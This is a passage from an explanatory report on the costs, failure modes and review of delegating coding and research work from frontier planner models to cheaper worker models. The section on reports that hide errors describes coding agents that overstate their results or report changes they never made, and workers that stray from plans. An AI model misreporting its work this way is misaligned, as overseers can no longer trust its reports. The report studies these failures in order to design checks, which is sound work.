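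When Gu and Lin kept the same instructions but used Sol for the workers too, the total cost was 60% of the cost of using Sol alone. With Qwen as the worker, Sol's part came to 33% of the Sol-alone cost. If planning cost the same in both cases, the Sol workers cost 27% of the Sol-alone cost, or about 57 cents a task, compared with 10 cents for Qwen. So r times x, the cost of Qwen's work relative to Sol's, was roughly 0.18.

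Chutes' prices for Qwen are 51 times lower than Sol's for new input, 26 times lower for cached input, but only 8 times lower for output. If Qwen had used the same number of tokens of each kind as Sol, r times x would be at most 0.125. So Qwen must have used considerably more of at least one kind of token, which offsets some of its price advantage, but far from all of it.

### Where the savings come from

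The "Sol alone" baseline also involves delegation, because the standard harness lets a model delegate to copies of itself. Sol did this on 98% of DeepSWE tasks, and the copies accounted for 53% of the bill. Moving their work to a cheap model explains about 80% of the saving. The rest came from the planner taking 46 to 48 turns per task instead of 84.

Gu and Lin got this division of work with a short instruction for the planner to take as few steps of its own as possible, because it reprocesses its full context at each one. Workers find the relevant code, reproduce bugs and run tests, while the planner makes the code changes. The instruction also has the planner start independent subtasks together, wait for them without repeatedly checking on them, and work without a task list. Sol alone made about 23 calls per task for task lists and messages to its subagents, and nearly all of these disappeared.

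For each DeepSWE task, the Qwen workers searched the code about 24 times, read about 30 files or parts of files and ran tests 12 times. They also wrote about four files, nearly all throwaway scripts outside the project.

Gu and Lin then separately tested the effects of the instruction and the worker model on DeepSWE. The percentages below are Sol's bill, including any Sol workers, compared with the bill for Sol alone.

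| Workers | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 29 solved, 100% | 34 solved, 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 solved, 55% | 29 solved, 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 solved, 51% | 30 solved, 34% |

They attribute roughly three fifths of the saving to the instruction, because adding it first saves 40 points and then switching to Qwen saves another 27. But the split depends on the order. Switching to Qwen first saves 45 points, which leaves 22 for the instruction, or a third of the total. Averaging the two orders, as in the AgentCARD calculation, gives the instruction a little under half. That is still a large effect for a few sentences of text, and a team could get the 40% saving without setting up a second model.

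The instruction mattered more for quality with the smaller worker. Without it, the team with MiniCPM solved seven fewer tasks than Sol alone, a loss that disappeared when the instruction was added. Even without the instruction, spending on Sol per solved task would have fallen from $3.64 to about $2.45, so a low cost per success can hide a loss of ability.

Working alone on a sample of 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved 5 and MiniCPM none. If a cascade gave every task to Qwen first, 25 of the 30 would still need the frontier model. Even if Qwen were free and the check perfect, the cascade could save only about 17%, assuming the tasks all cost about the same. As workers, the two models performed almost equally well because they only had to find and report facts, though MiniCPM took 106 calls per task compared with Qwen's 82.

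The samples are too small to rule out a modest loss of quality. With 50 tasks, chance could easily move a score by three or four, so Sol's score of 34 with Sol workers may not be a real improvement either. Gu and Lin also sampled only from tasks that every system had finished without an infrastructure failure, which excludes some of the problems a working system would have. The drop in cost is much better supported than the claim of equal quality, because it is large and appears on all three sets.

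### Longer jobs and different planners

Savings grew with the length of the job. On coding tasks that took Sol fewer than 25 calls when it worked alone, its median bill with workers was about 60% of the original, though delegation raised the bill on 11% of those tasks. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, the median was about a quarter of the original, and delegation never raised the bill. These figures leave out the workers' own cost, which is a larger share of the original bill on short jobs. Qwen added about 13% of the original bill on SWE-bench Verified and 5% on DeepSWE.

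Delegation saves more on long jobs because it spares the planner more re-reading. On a short job there's little to re-read, and the planner still has to read the problem, brief a worker and read its report.

The saving also depends on how the planner works. Gu and Lin repeated the DeepSWE test with Claude Opus 5.5 as planner, and its bill fell by only 31%. Sol usually makes an early attempt, then edits, tests and fixes it over many steps. Opus plans before acting, so when working alone it needed 18 turns per task, compared with Sol's 84.

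The workers had less to take over from Opus than from Sol. They did about 21 turns per task for Opus and 94 for Sol. Opus used them mostly to learn about the code before its first edit, and its own turns fell from 18 to 13, roughly in line with the drop in its bill. It also solved slightly more tasks with workers, an average of 38 of 50 compared with 34 alone, so some of the delegated work may have improved its answers rather than lowered costs.

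A team therefore can't apply Sol's 67% saving to another frontier model. The team needs a record of that model doing the same kind of job alone. The cost of the model's calls for searching, running commands and reading logs gives a first estimate of d. If the model already does little of this work, a worker can't save much, however low its price.

### Search and the price of "free" workers

Sol answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both alone and with Qwen workers, but the workers cut its average bill from 9.1 cents to 3.7 cents. The workers saved more when Sol had more text to read. When the documents were files on a computer, Sol could run a command that printed only the matching lines, and workers cut the bill to 63% of the original. When Sol had to use a search engine that returned whole documents, workers cut the bill to between a quarter and a third of the original. The harness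 also made reviewing cheaper by marking whether each quotation in the workers' reports appeared in the cited document.

But these figures count Qwen as free, and the Qwen workers made an average of 194 calls per question. The search logs don't contain the token counts needed to price those calls. On the coding tasks, a Qwen call cost about a tenth of a cent at Chutes' rates. At that price, 194 calls would cost about 19 cents, more than twice the cost of having Sol answer alone.

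Search calls were probably cheaper, since Qwen answered without extended reasoning, but delegation would save money only if each call cost less than about 0.03 cents. The search result is therefore good evidence that a team can shift work away from the frontier model, but weak evidence that using a rented worker to do so saves money.

Workers on a team's own hardware also take up processor time. Gu and Lin count only the frontier bill because that is the limiting expense for someone with an idle graphics card. But an AI lab usually has other uses for its graphics processors, and a processor serving a worker model can't train anything at the same time.

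### Jobs where delegation didn't pay

AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) tested continuous coding, where an agent builds a whole program and each part depends on the ones before it. The task was to build a small web chat application. In the first runs, the planners had optional workers and were urged to delegate, but none of the seven setups did. In later runs, the planner had to leave the coding to a worker.

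| Planner and worker | Score out of 100 | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 97 | 18 | $4.04 |
| Opus 4.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 25 | $5.77 |
| Opus 4.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 19 | $3.49 |
| Opus 4.7 with Kimi K2.6, run separately | 97 | 30–40 | about $5–7 |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort with GPT-5.4 at medium effort | 94 | 30 | about $1–3 |

Kimi wrote the entire program for 37 cents, so making Kimi free would hardly have reduced the total. Nearly all the cost came from the planner reading each result, working out the next step and writing the next brief. AkitaOnRails says that this kind of orchestration costs three times as much as Opus alone, but it compares the total for two orchestrated runs with the cost of one Opus run. The blog estimates that the planner cost $11 for the 14 subtasks across both runs. Kimi's run had five of them, so its share of the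 planner's cost plus Kimi's 37 cents would be about $4.30, roughly what Opus cost alone.

The table also mixes harnesses. The runs with Sonnet and Haiku used Claude Code, where Opus alone had cost $6.74 and produced worse code. Compared with that run, Haiku cut the cost almost in half. An earlier table in the post lists the $4.04 run at $1.10. The clearest exception to the negative result is GPT-5.4, which cost about $16 alone. Most setups had only one run, but delegation seems to have saved little or nothing with Opus on this job and may have saved a lot with GPT-5.4.

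Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found a clearer loss when Claude Opus 5.5 handed small coding tasks to an open model with 30 billion parameters running on Jain's own equipment. Jain divides the planner's cost into reading the context, writing the specification, reviewing the result and recovering from failures.

Opus alone solved 15 of 15 tasks at an average of 13.6 cents each. With the worker, it solved 12 of 15 under one policy, at 21.4 cents per solved task, and 14 of 15 under another, at 19.9 cents. Opus's bill per attempted task was 26% higher under the first policy and 37% higher under the second than when it worked alone, so k + b was greater than 1 and delegation would have lost money even if the worker had been free. In a separate trial, a delegated task took 126 seconds, compared with 27 without delegation.

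On a second set of tasks, delegating to another open model, Nemotron Cascade 2, cost 8.6 times as much per success as using Opus alone, partly because a strict check rejected code for small changes in the names of function inputs. If the seven Nemotron solutions that this check wrongly rejected had counted, each success would still have cost about 83 cents, compared with 15 cents for Opus alone.

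These were very small jobs, and both Jain and AkitaOnRails had the worker write the code. Delegent mostly handed over searching and testing. Jain also describes a system called Scrouting, in which a small model explores the code and frontier models fix the bugs. It solved 159 of 266 tasks, compared with 158 for the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solved task. Handing over the coding can still save money on a much larger job, as it did for Cursor, because the planner's overhead is spread over far more work.

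AkitaOnRails points out that on a flat monthly subscription, an extra call costs nothing until the user reaches the plan's limit. For individual researchers on such a plan, delegation can make the allowance last longer, but it saves no money if they never reach the limit.

### Caching and waiting

A comparison that left out caching would exaggerate the benefits of delegation, because it would charge the frontier model full price every time it re-read its context. Gu and Lin avoided this by using the cache for both systems. They calculated Sol's bill as

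`cost = $2 T_new + $0.10 T_cached + $10 T_out`

with each T in millions of tokens. This leaves out a charge that OpenAI lists for writing text to the cache, $2.50 per million tokens for 30 minutes of storage. If that replaces the ordinary $2 input price, as it does at Anthropic, the omission understates each bill by at most a fifth. It affects Sol's bill with and without workers, so the percentage saved should change by less.

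Caching matters for the workers too. Between 86% and 90% of Qwen's input on coding tasks was text from its previous call, for which Chutes charges a tenth of the normal price. Without the discount, Qwen's input would have cost four to five times as much. On local hardware, losing the cache means longer waits. In Jain's records of a local Gemma model, the median wait for the first word was 69 seconds when the model had to process a long context from scratch, and 2.8 seconds when it could reuse at least 90% of it. The two groups of calls differed in other ways, but a worker that keeps losing its cache will be slow.

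Delegation slowed the work even with good caching. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with Qwen workers and 25 without, and delegation roughly doubled the time for the short SWE-bench Verified tasks. The delay depends a good deal on the hardware, which Gu and Lin shared with other users.

A 13-minute wait hardly matters if a job runs overnight. But if a researcher paid $60 an hour has to sit through it, the wait costs $13, ten times the $1.30 that delegation saved on the average DeepSWE task. Research agents usually spend much longer than 13 minutes waiting for training runs, so a slow worker model may add little to the total time. The delay could still be expensive if processors sit idle while the model reads the logs.

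Those long waits make the planner's cache more important. Suppose a planner on GPT-6.2 Astra has 100,000 tokens of context and checks in after each of three training runs, three hours apart. At OpenAI's prices, storing the context costs $1.00 for 30 minutes or $2.00 for 12 hours, and each cached read costs 4 cents. The 30-minute cache expires before each check, so the context has to be stored four times, for a total of $4.00. The 12-hour cache lasts through all three checks, for a total of $2.12. Anthropic stores text for an hour at most, so a planner on Fable 5.2 can't use the longer storage. A cheaper option with either company is to save the plan and results to a file and restart from a few thousand tokens, at the risk of losing any detail the planner didn't save.

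## Where delegation fails and how the failures are caught

Cheap workers save money only if their mistakes don't end up in the final result. Some of those mistakes start with the planner, which can split a job that should have stayed whole or write a brief that leads to a wrong answer even when followed exactly.

### Jobs that are better left whole

Delegation fails most clearly on strictly sequential jobs, such as debugging or the PlanCraft task. The broadest controlled comparison of teams with single agents is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a 2026 paper by Kim, Gu and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five structures and three model families, changing only the model and the team's structure while keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. The best predictor of whether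 a team would help was a single agent's score on the same task. Once that score passed a certain threshold, adding agents was unlikely to improve it. The threshold correctly predicted a team's effect in 94% of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of computer terminal tasks.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams can amplify errors, to a degree that depends on the single agent's score. The evidence for this is moderate (p = 0.030). Their statistical model correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of held-out configurations but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it's a better guide to which structure to use than to how much it will help.

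Teams are therefore most likely to disappoint on jobs that one agent already does well. They can still save money there, as they did in the Delegent tests.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. The loss may be smaller when a planner gives each agent a separate part of the job.

Planners also delegate subtasks in the wrong order. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, agents sometimes delegated a subtask before the things it depended on existed. If the planner lists the files each subtask needs, the harness can prevent this by holding the subtask back until they exist. A chain of dependent steps should go to one worker or stay with the planner.

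### Briefs with missing or wrong information

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out what each worker needs to know. It gave 33 models 110 scenarios, each with a list of roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information. The models had to assign the pieces to the roles and write the briefs. An answer passed only if it gave every role everything it needed and nothing else. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 42.7% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol.

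That standard is very strict, since an extra sentence rarely ruins a worker's job. The omissions are more worrying. Depending on how the roles were arranged, models failed to pass shared background to roles that produce work 12% to 39% of the time, and to roles that review work 17% to 45% of the time. Sun and colleagues didn't run the workers, so they couldn't measure how much harm the omissions do.

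In one case described in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a planner's brief to a coding worker left out the name of the field that would contain uploaded files. The planner's instructions had specified the name, `file_data`. The worker's code looked for `content`, `data` and `b64` instead, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

A planner can also add false information. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested models on lists of unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. These lists should be ideal for delegation because each item is a separate search. For older facts, a single agent and a planner that had to delegate every search both averaged 77%. For facts more recent than the models' training data, the single agent averaged 75% and the planner 66%, although the planner's workers used the same model and search tool as the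 single agent.

Some delegations failed because planners filled gaps in their knowledge with guesses. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book, GPT-5 told its worker to look up a song with that title. The worker correctly found that the song came out in 2015, but the original question was about the book. When GPT-5 had to delegate and described a new item as a book, film or song, it was right only 6% of the time. Research planners are likely to have the same problem, since new projects often use methods and software newer than the planner's training data.

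Such additions help when they are correct, so banning them would be a poor remedy. In another case, the planner named a book's author, which helped the worker find the right book. A planner can instead include the original request, mark which details it has checked, and ask the worker to report anything that conflicts with them. The worker may need to be asked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that models tend to follow a request instead of challenging it, much as junior staff hesitate to question a senior colleague.

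Attaching files helps with omissions. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns a physics theory into computer-checkable proofs. The system's planner can attach an earlier worker's notes or a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. A research planner could likewise attach a list of failed experiments.

### Workers that depart from the plan

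A worker can also fail to follow good instructions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then carry it out one action at a time. A program checked whether the model completed the planned steps in order, allowing other actions in between. The study tested three fairly small or inexpensive models on web tasks, software bugs and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

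In the headline result, models followed the plan in 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, though the detailed results give 12% for one model on software bugs. Models followed longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 39% of plans with four or five steps and 10% of plans with eight to ten.

These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the program agreed only weakly with two human judges (a kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the judges agreed with each other about as weakly. The same model wrote and carried out each plan, so the study didn't test what happens when a planner gives its plan to a different model. Departing from a plan can also be sensible when the plan turns out to be wrong.

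Oota and colleagues then had software enforce the plan instead of only showing it to the model. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% to 92% with the best method, which tried several plans and kept the most promising attempt. A fairer comparison is the 84% DeepSeek reached when a planner split the task into subgoals and gave each one to a worker. It reached only 56% when it followed a fixed plan without revising it. On software bugs, splitting the task into subgoals raised success from 36% to 44%.

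Delegation can help keep workers from straying from the plan, since a worker with one subgoal has less of the plan to follow. In experiments, the harness can also launch each run from the planner's settings file and save the settings the run actually used. If a worker halves the batch size, the saved settings will show the change even if the worker doesn't mention it.

### Reports that hide errors

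The planner can often repair a mistake if the worker reports it accurately. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found many inaccurate reports, and 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. The false claim was more convincing because the agent had made a real edit. Agents also overstate results in research write-ups.

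*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had described and found that 10.3% involved agents misreporting their own actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported updating it. People are more likely to write about failures than about ordinary work, so 10.3% isn't the rate of false reports in normal use.

A report can also hide an error even if everything in it is true. When websites refused to load in tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, while planners that had to delegate answered 54% correctly. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, but a planner sees only the worker's final answer. Telling workers to report pages they couldn't open raised GPT-5's accuracy on economic growth figures from 35% to 44%, still well below the 89% it scored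 working alone. The same instruction coincided with a drop from 73% to 64% for GPT-OSS, an open model.

Asking for honest reports is therefore not enough, and the harness should check the result itself. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system that tests a worker's output whenever the worker reports that it is done. The system also guards against workers wrongly reporting that they are stuck or that a task is impossible. In research, a worker could report that a method doesn't work when the real problem is a bug in its code, so negative results need checking as well as impressive ones.

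*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes a system that accepts a task as complete only after observing the resulting state and keeps failed attempts on record even if a later one succeeds. For training runs, the harness can check each log for the final loss and keep the logs of runs that crashed.

### Problems that no agent owns

A team's combined work can be faulty even when every worker finishes its own part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one planner and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

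The agents couldn't meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one they sacrificed. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of those 28 and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gap on another.

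To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for the three behaviors reduced the gap by 84%, to 4 points.

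This is good evidence, but not proof, that diffusion of responsibility was a large part of the problem. The experimenters observed these behaviors instead of assigning them, and the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviors explained only 16% of the gap, which wasn't statistically significant.

The table shows how several changes affected the average safety score, in points compared with the ordinary team:

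| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder responsible for safety | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Shared safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Responsible coder and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The responsible coder could change any file, including other coders' work. Making every coder responsible didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review each other. The safety document barely affected how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making their decisions more cautious.

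All the models were from Anthropic, and choosing between safety and cost is different from getting an experiment right. But an ablation study has the same structure. Four workers can each run their version correctly without anyone checking that they all used the same test data. In a related problem, Cursor's planners sometimes designed the same component twice.

### Planners that accept bad work and reject good work

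The planner is often the last to see a mistake before it reaches the user. In *Lost in Delegation*, GPT-5 assigned a worker to find the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker guessed 1913 and the planner accepted it. In another case, a planner rejected the correct year for a book because it remembered a different one. Planners also sent tasks out again after 6% to 9% of correct answers, which costs money even if the final answer doesn't change.

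*OrchestraBench* (2026) cites an experiment on graduate-level science questions in which at least one agent was right 95.5% of the time, but the combined answer was right only 87.4% of the time. If the planner chose better among the agents' answers, it could gain at most those 8.1 percentage points. It would probably gain less, because an agent can be right by luck and give the planner no reason to prefer its answer.

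A planner should therefore check the result against both its own brief and the original request. That check would have exposed the song and the film. The planner should also overrule a worker only when it has a source, a log or a failed test to support it, because its own memory may be out of date.

### How errors add up

Suppose a project has 20 steps, each with an error rate e, and review catches and repairs a share s of the errors. If errors are independent, then

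`chance that all 20 steps are right = (1 − e(1 − s))^20`

Without review, a 20-step workflow whose steps are each 95% reliable has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing with every step correct. If review catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance rises to 82%.

That assumes the reviewer never introduces errors into correct steps. If it does so in 1% of them, the chance falls to 67%.

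A second review helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. If it independently caught 80% of them, the chance of complete success would rise from 82% to 96%. But if the first review caught every crash and missed every subtle statistical mistake, another review by the same model may well miss the same mistakes and leave the chance at 82%.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models and points out a limit on any system that answers by picking one model's answer:

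`accuracy ≤ 1 − β`

where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't reveal β, so a group of models can look diverse and still fail together on the same questions. Chen deals with several models answering one question, not with successive steps, but a reviewer that only chooses between workers' answers has the same limit. Running a test can get around it by bringing in new information.

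Errors at different steps are often related too. Suppose each of the twelve training runs in the learning-rate project has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all twelve runs are right 54% of the time. If the only possible error is a bug in the data-loading code they share, all twelve are right 95% of the time and all twelve are wrong the other 5%.

At the same average error rate, the chance that every run succeeds is higher when errors are shared than when they are independent. But shared errors are harder to catch, because twelve runs with the same bug can produce fully consistent results, whereas a single bad run may stand out from the two others with the same settings.

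### What makes review cheap or expensive

Review takes little work if software can do it, or if the worker supplies evidence that is quick to check. A test suite takes seconds to run, and a harness can check whether a quotation appears in its source, as Delegent's does. Reading full transcripts is much more expensive. If twelve workers each produce an 80,000-token transcript, reading them all once with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $7.68, compared with about 4 cents for twelve 400-token reports.

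For experiments, the larger cost is computing. The earlier brief allowed 40 GPU-hours for three runs, so all twelve runs take about 160 GPU-hours.

| Check | Error it can catch | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compare saved settings and logs with the reports | A changed batch size or misreported loss | 0 |
| Repeat one run | A result that doesn't reproduce | 13 |
| Try five peak learning rates with the old method | An untuned baseline | 67 |
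| Write the code again and repeat every run | A silent bug | 160 |

Untuned baselines are a common cause of false improvements. If a researcher tries five learning rates with a new schedule and only one with the old, the new schedule may win because of the extra tuning. Reading the report or repeating the runs won't show whether it did, so somebody has to tune the old schedule too.

When test examples leak into the training data, software can easily find exact copies, but reworded copies are harder to find. If the team finds a leak, it may have to remove the examples and redo all the training.

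Silent bugs can be the worst failures, because rerunning the same code repeats them. Someone who reads the code carefully may find a bug in minutes, but confirming that there is none can take as much work as redoing the experiment.

Checking every experiment this thoroughly would waste money. If an experiment has a 5% chance of a serious error and an audit finds 80% of such errors, the audit catches one 4% of the time. An audit that costs as much as the experiment is worthwhile only if an undetected error would cost more than 25 times as much as the audit. That could easily be true when the result decides how to train a large model, but it's unlikely for one of fifty exploratory tests.

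### Reviewing a delegated ablation study

For the learning-rate project, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Before any training, the planner writes a document that fixes the four versions, the test data, the number of steps, the seeds and the amount of tuning for each version. It also sets how large a difference would count as an improvement. Every brief includes this document.
2. The planner makes one worker responsible for the whole comparison. This worker trains none of the four versions but can stop any run, fix shared code and order repeats.
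3. The responsible worker runs the old method through the complete pipeline and compares the result with a known one. It also searches the training data for test examples. A fault at this stage would spoil all twelve runs.
4. The harness launches the runs from saved settings files. Afterward, software confirms that only the schedule differs, that every run reached step 20,000, and that the reported losses match the logs.
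5. Software picks one finished run at random, and a different worker repeats it from the brief. The workers don't know in advance which run it will be.
6. The planner examines the loss curves, the differences between seeds and the list of restarts. If the new schedule had more tuning than the old one, the planner orders the same amount for the old one before it draws a conclusion.
7. If the result will decide how to spend much more computing, a worker that hasn't seen the code writes the schedules again from the document. Comparing the learning rates that the two programs produce at every step takes seconds and needs no training. If they differ, the planner finds out which program is wrong and repeats the affected runs.

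Software or a cheap model can do most of steps 3 to 5. Steps 1 and 6 need the frontier model because they involve deciding what would make the comparison fair. Step 7 can catch a mistake in the schedule but not in the data or evaluation code, so a very expensive decision may still justify repeating the whole study with independent code.

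## Which AI research tasks can go to cheaper models

Most of the evidence on cheap worker models comes from coding and search. In 2026, several groups tested models on machine-learning research, but few set out to compare cheap models with expensive ones.

When only frontier models do a task well, paying for one solves the problem. But if no model does the task well, the frontier model's answer may be hardly more trustworthy than the cheap model's, and a person should probably decide.

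### Choosing a problem

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good research proposal from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. A model reads both proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

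The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

These labels record opinions, not how the projects turned out. The researchers' estimated agreement before their discussions was only 53%, so a model could disagree with them and be right. Fable did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one fits that question.

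TASTE can't show whether a cheap model would choose problems less well than a frontier model, because nearly every model scores within the margin of error of chance. Its results are a reason to have a person choose the problem, whichever planner the team uses.

Models can produce research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly chose its own question and carried it through to a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody compared those ratings with human decisions. The one or two sentences that set the research area also changed the kind of research the agent produced, so a person still had considerable influence over the choice of question.

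### Designing experiments

Experiment design has the strongest results of any research stage. *Research taste* is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two by giving a model a fixed problem and letting it direct the experiments.

The model under test acts as the designer, which is the planner in this setup, and its one worker is a coding agent. The designer describes an experiment in words, and the coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single H100 graphics processor and reports the results. The designer never sees the code and can't run any itself. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, in Claude Code. Two monitoring models read the messages between the designer and the coding agent. One rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the coding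 agent, and the other rejects reports that contain advice, so a good coding agent can't make up for a bad design.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. The designer has to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score is the trained model's average error across the nine languages. The designer has to decide how to filter out menus, spam and machine translations, and how often to repeat the Zulu pages, since the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu compared with 1.47 billion of Mandarin.

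Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on the H100 and 120 hours of clock time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coder under the same limits. The best expert attempt on each task is the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and gave each one six attempts per task.

Their main measure is

`compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours`

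with both counted at the final score of whichever did worse. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven barely changes its score. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coder and the processor, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

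Opus 5.5's advantage was mostly speed. After the full 40 hours, its improvement over a simple starting solution was only 1.14 times as large as the expert's. Still, a frontier model can design experiments if someone else chooses the problem and defines the score.

### What a weaker designer would lose

TasteVal didn't include any of the cheapest current models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. The nearest substitutes are GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which Jaffe and Sherburn classify as behind the frontier. They also ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, and using a lower level is another way to spend less on a planner.

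| Designer | Compute multiplier | Final improvement, relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, maximum effort | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, medium effort | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, low effort | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

By these figures, GLM 5.3 would need about four times as much compute as Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, and Kimi K3 about five times as much. With the full 40 hours, both models achieved about 22% less improvement than Opus 5.5. Using a weaker designer therefore reduces efficiency much more than final quality, at least on problems where 40 hours is plenty.

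Whether a cheap designer saves money depends on the size of the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn price the H100 at $2.50 an hour. If Opus 5.5 reached a result in 10 H100-hours, GLM 5.3 would need about 39, which would add roughly $72 in computing costs. All the model calls in an Opus 5.5 attempt, including the coder's, cost about $180, so a much cheaper designer might just about pay for itself. If Opus 5.5 needed 1,000 hours, the added cost at the same ratio would be about $7,200, though nobody has tested whether the ratio holds at that scale.

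The ratios are also rough. GLM's interval runs from 0.33 to 1.49, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the overall trend more than any one model's score. For example, Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is well within the margin of error. But since Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, it's a reasonable planner to try first.

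Cutting the planner's reasoning to save money seems counterproductive. Opus 5.0 was less than half as efficient at low effort as at maximum effort. Requiring up to 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output between experiments seemed to raise its efficiency by another 38%, though the gain could be due to chance. That version cost 42% more than using Opus 5.5.

Weaker designers don't seem to do much worse because of badly written descriptions. On average, the monitor rejected about one of GLM's 28 descriptions per attempt and 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. Experts had more than five rejected per attempt, mostly for leaving out details. The difference between the models is more likely to come from which experiments they choose and what they conclude from the results.

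This part of the evidence will go out of date quickly. The best designer's efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. GPT-5.2, which led then, scored 0.28, less than half of GLM 5.3's score. A second-tier model can now design experiments better than the best model could a year ago.

### Efficient tuning and real invention

Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as the efficient use of experiments, which is convenient to measure but narrower than what most researchers mean by the word. They had another model classify 540 of the final submissions. Some used a known recipe with different settings, some combined published methods, and some changed a method's structure. None contained a component new to the literature. They checked about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful attempts and found none there either.

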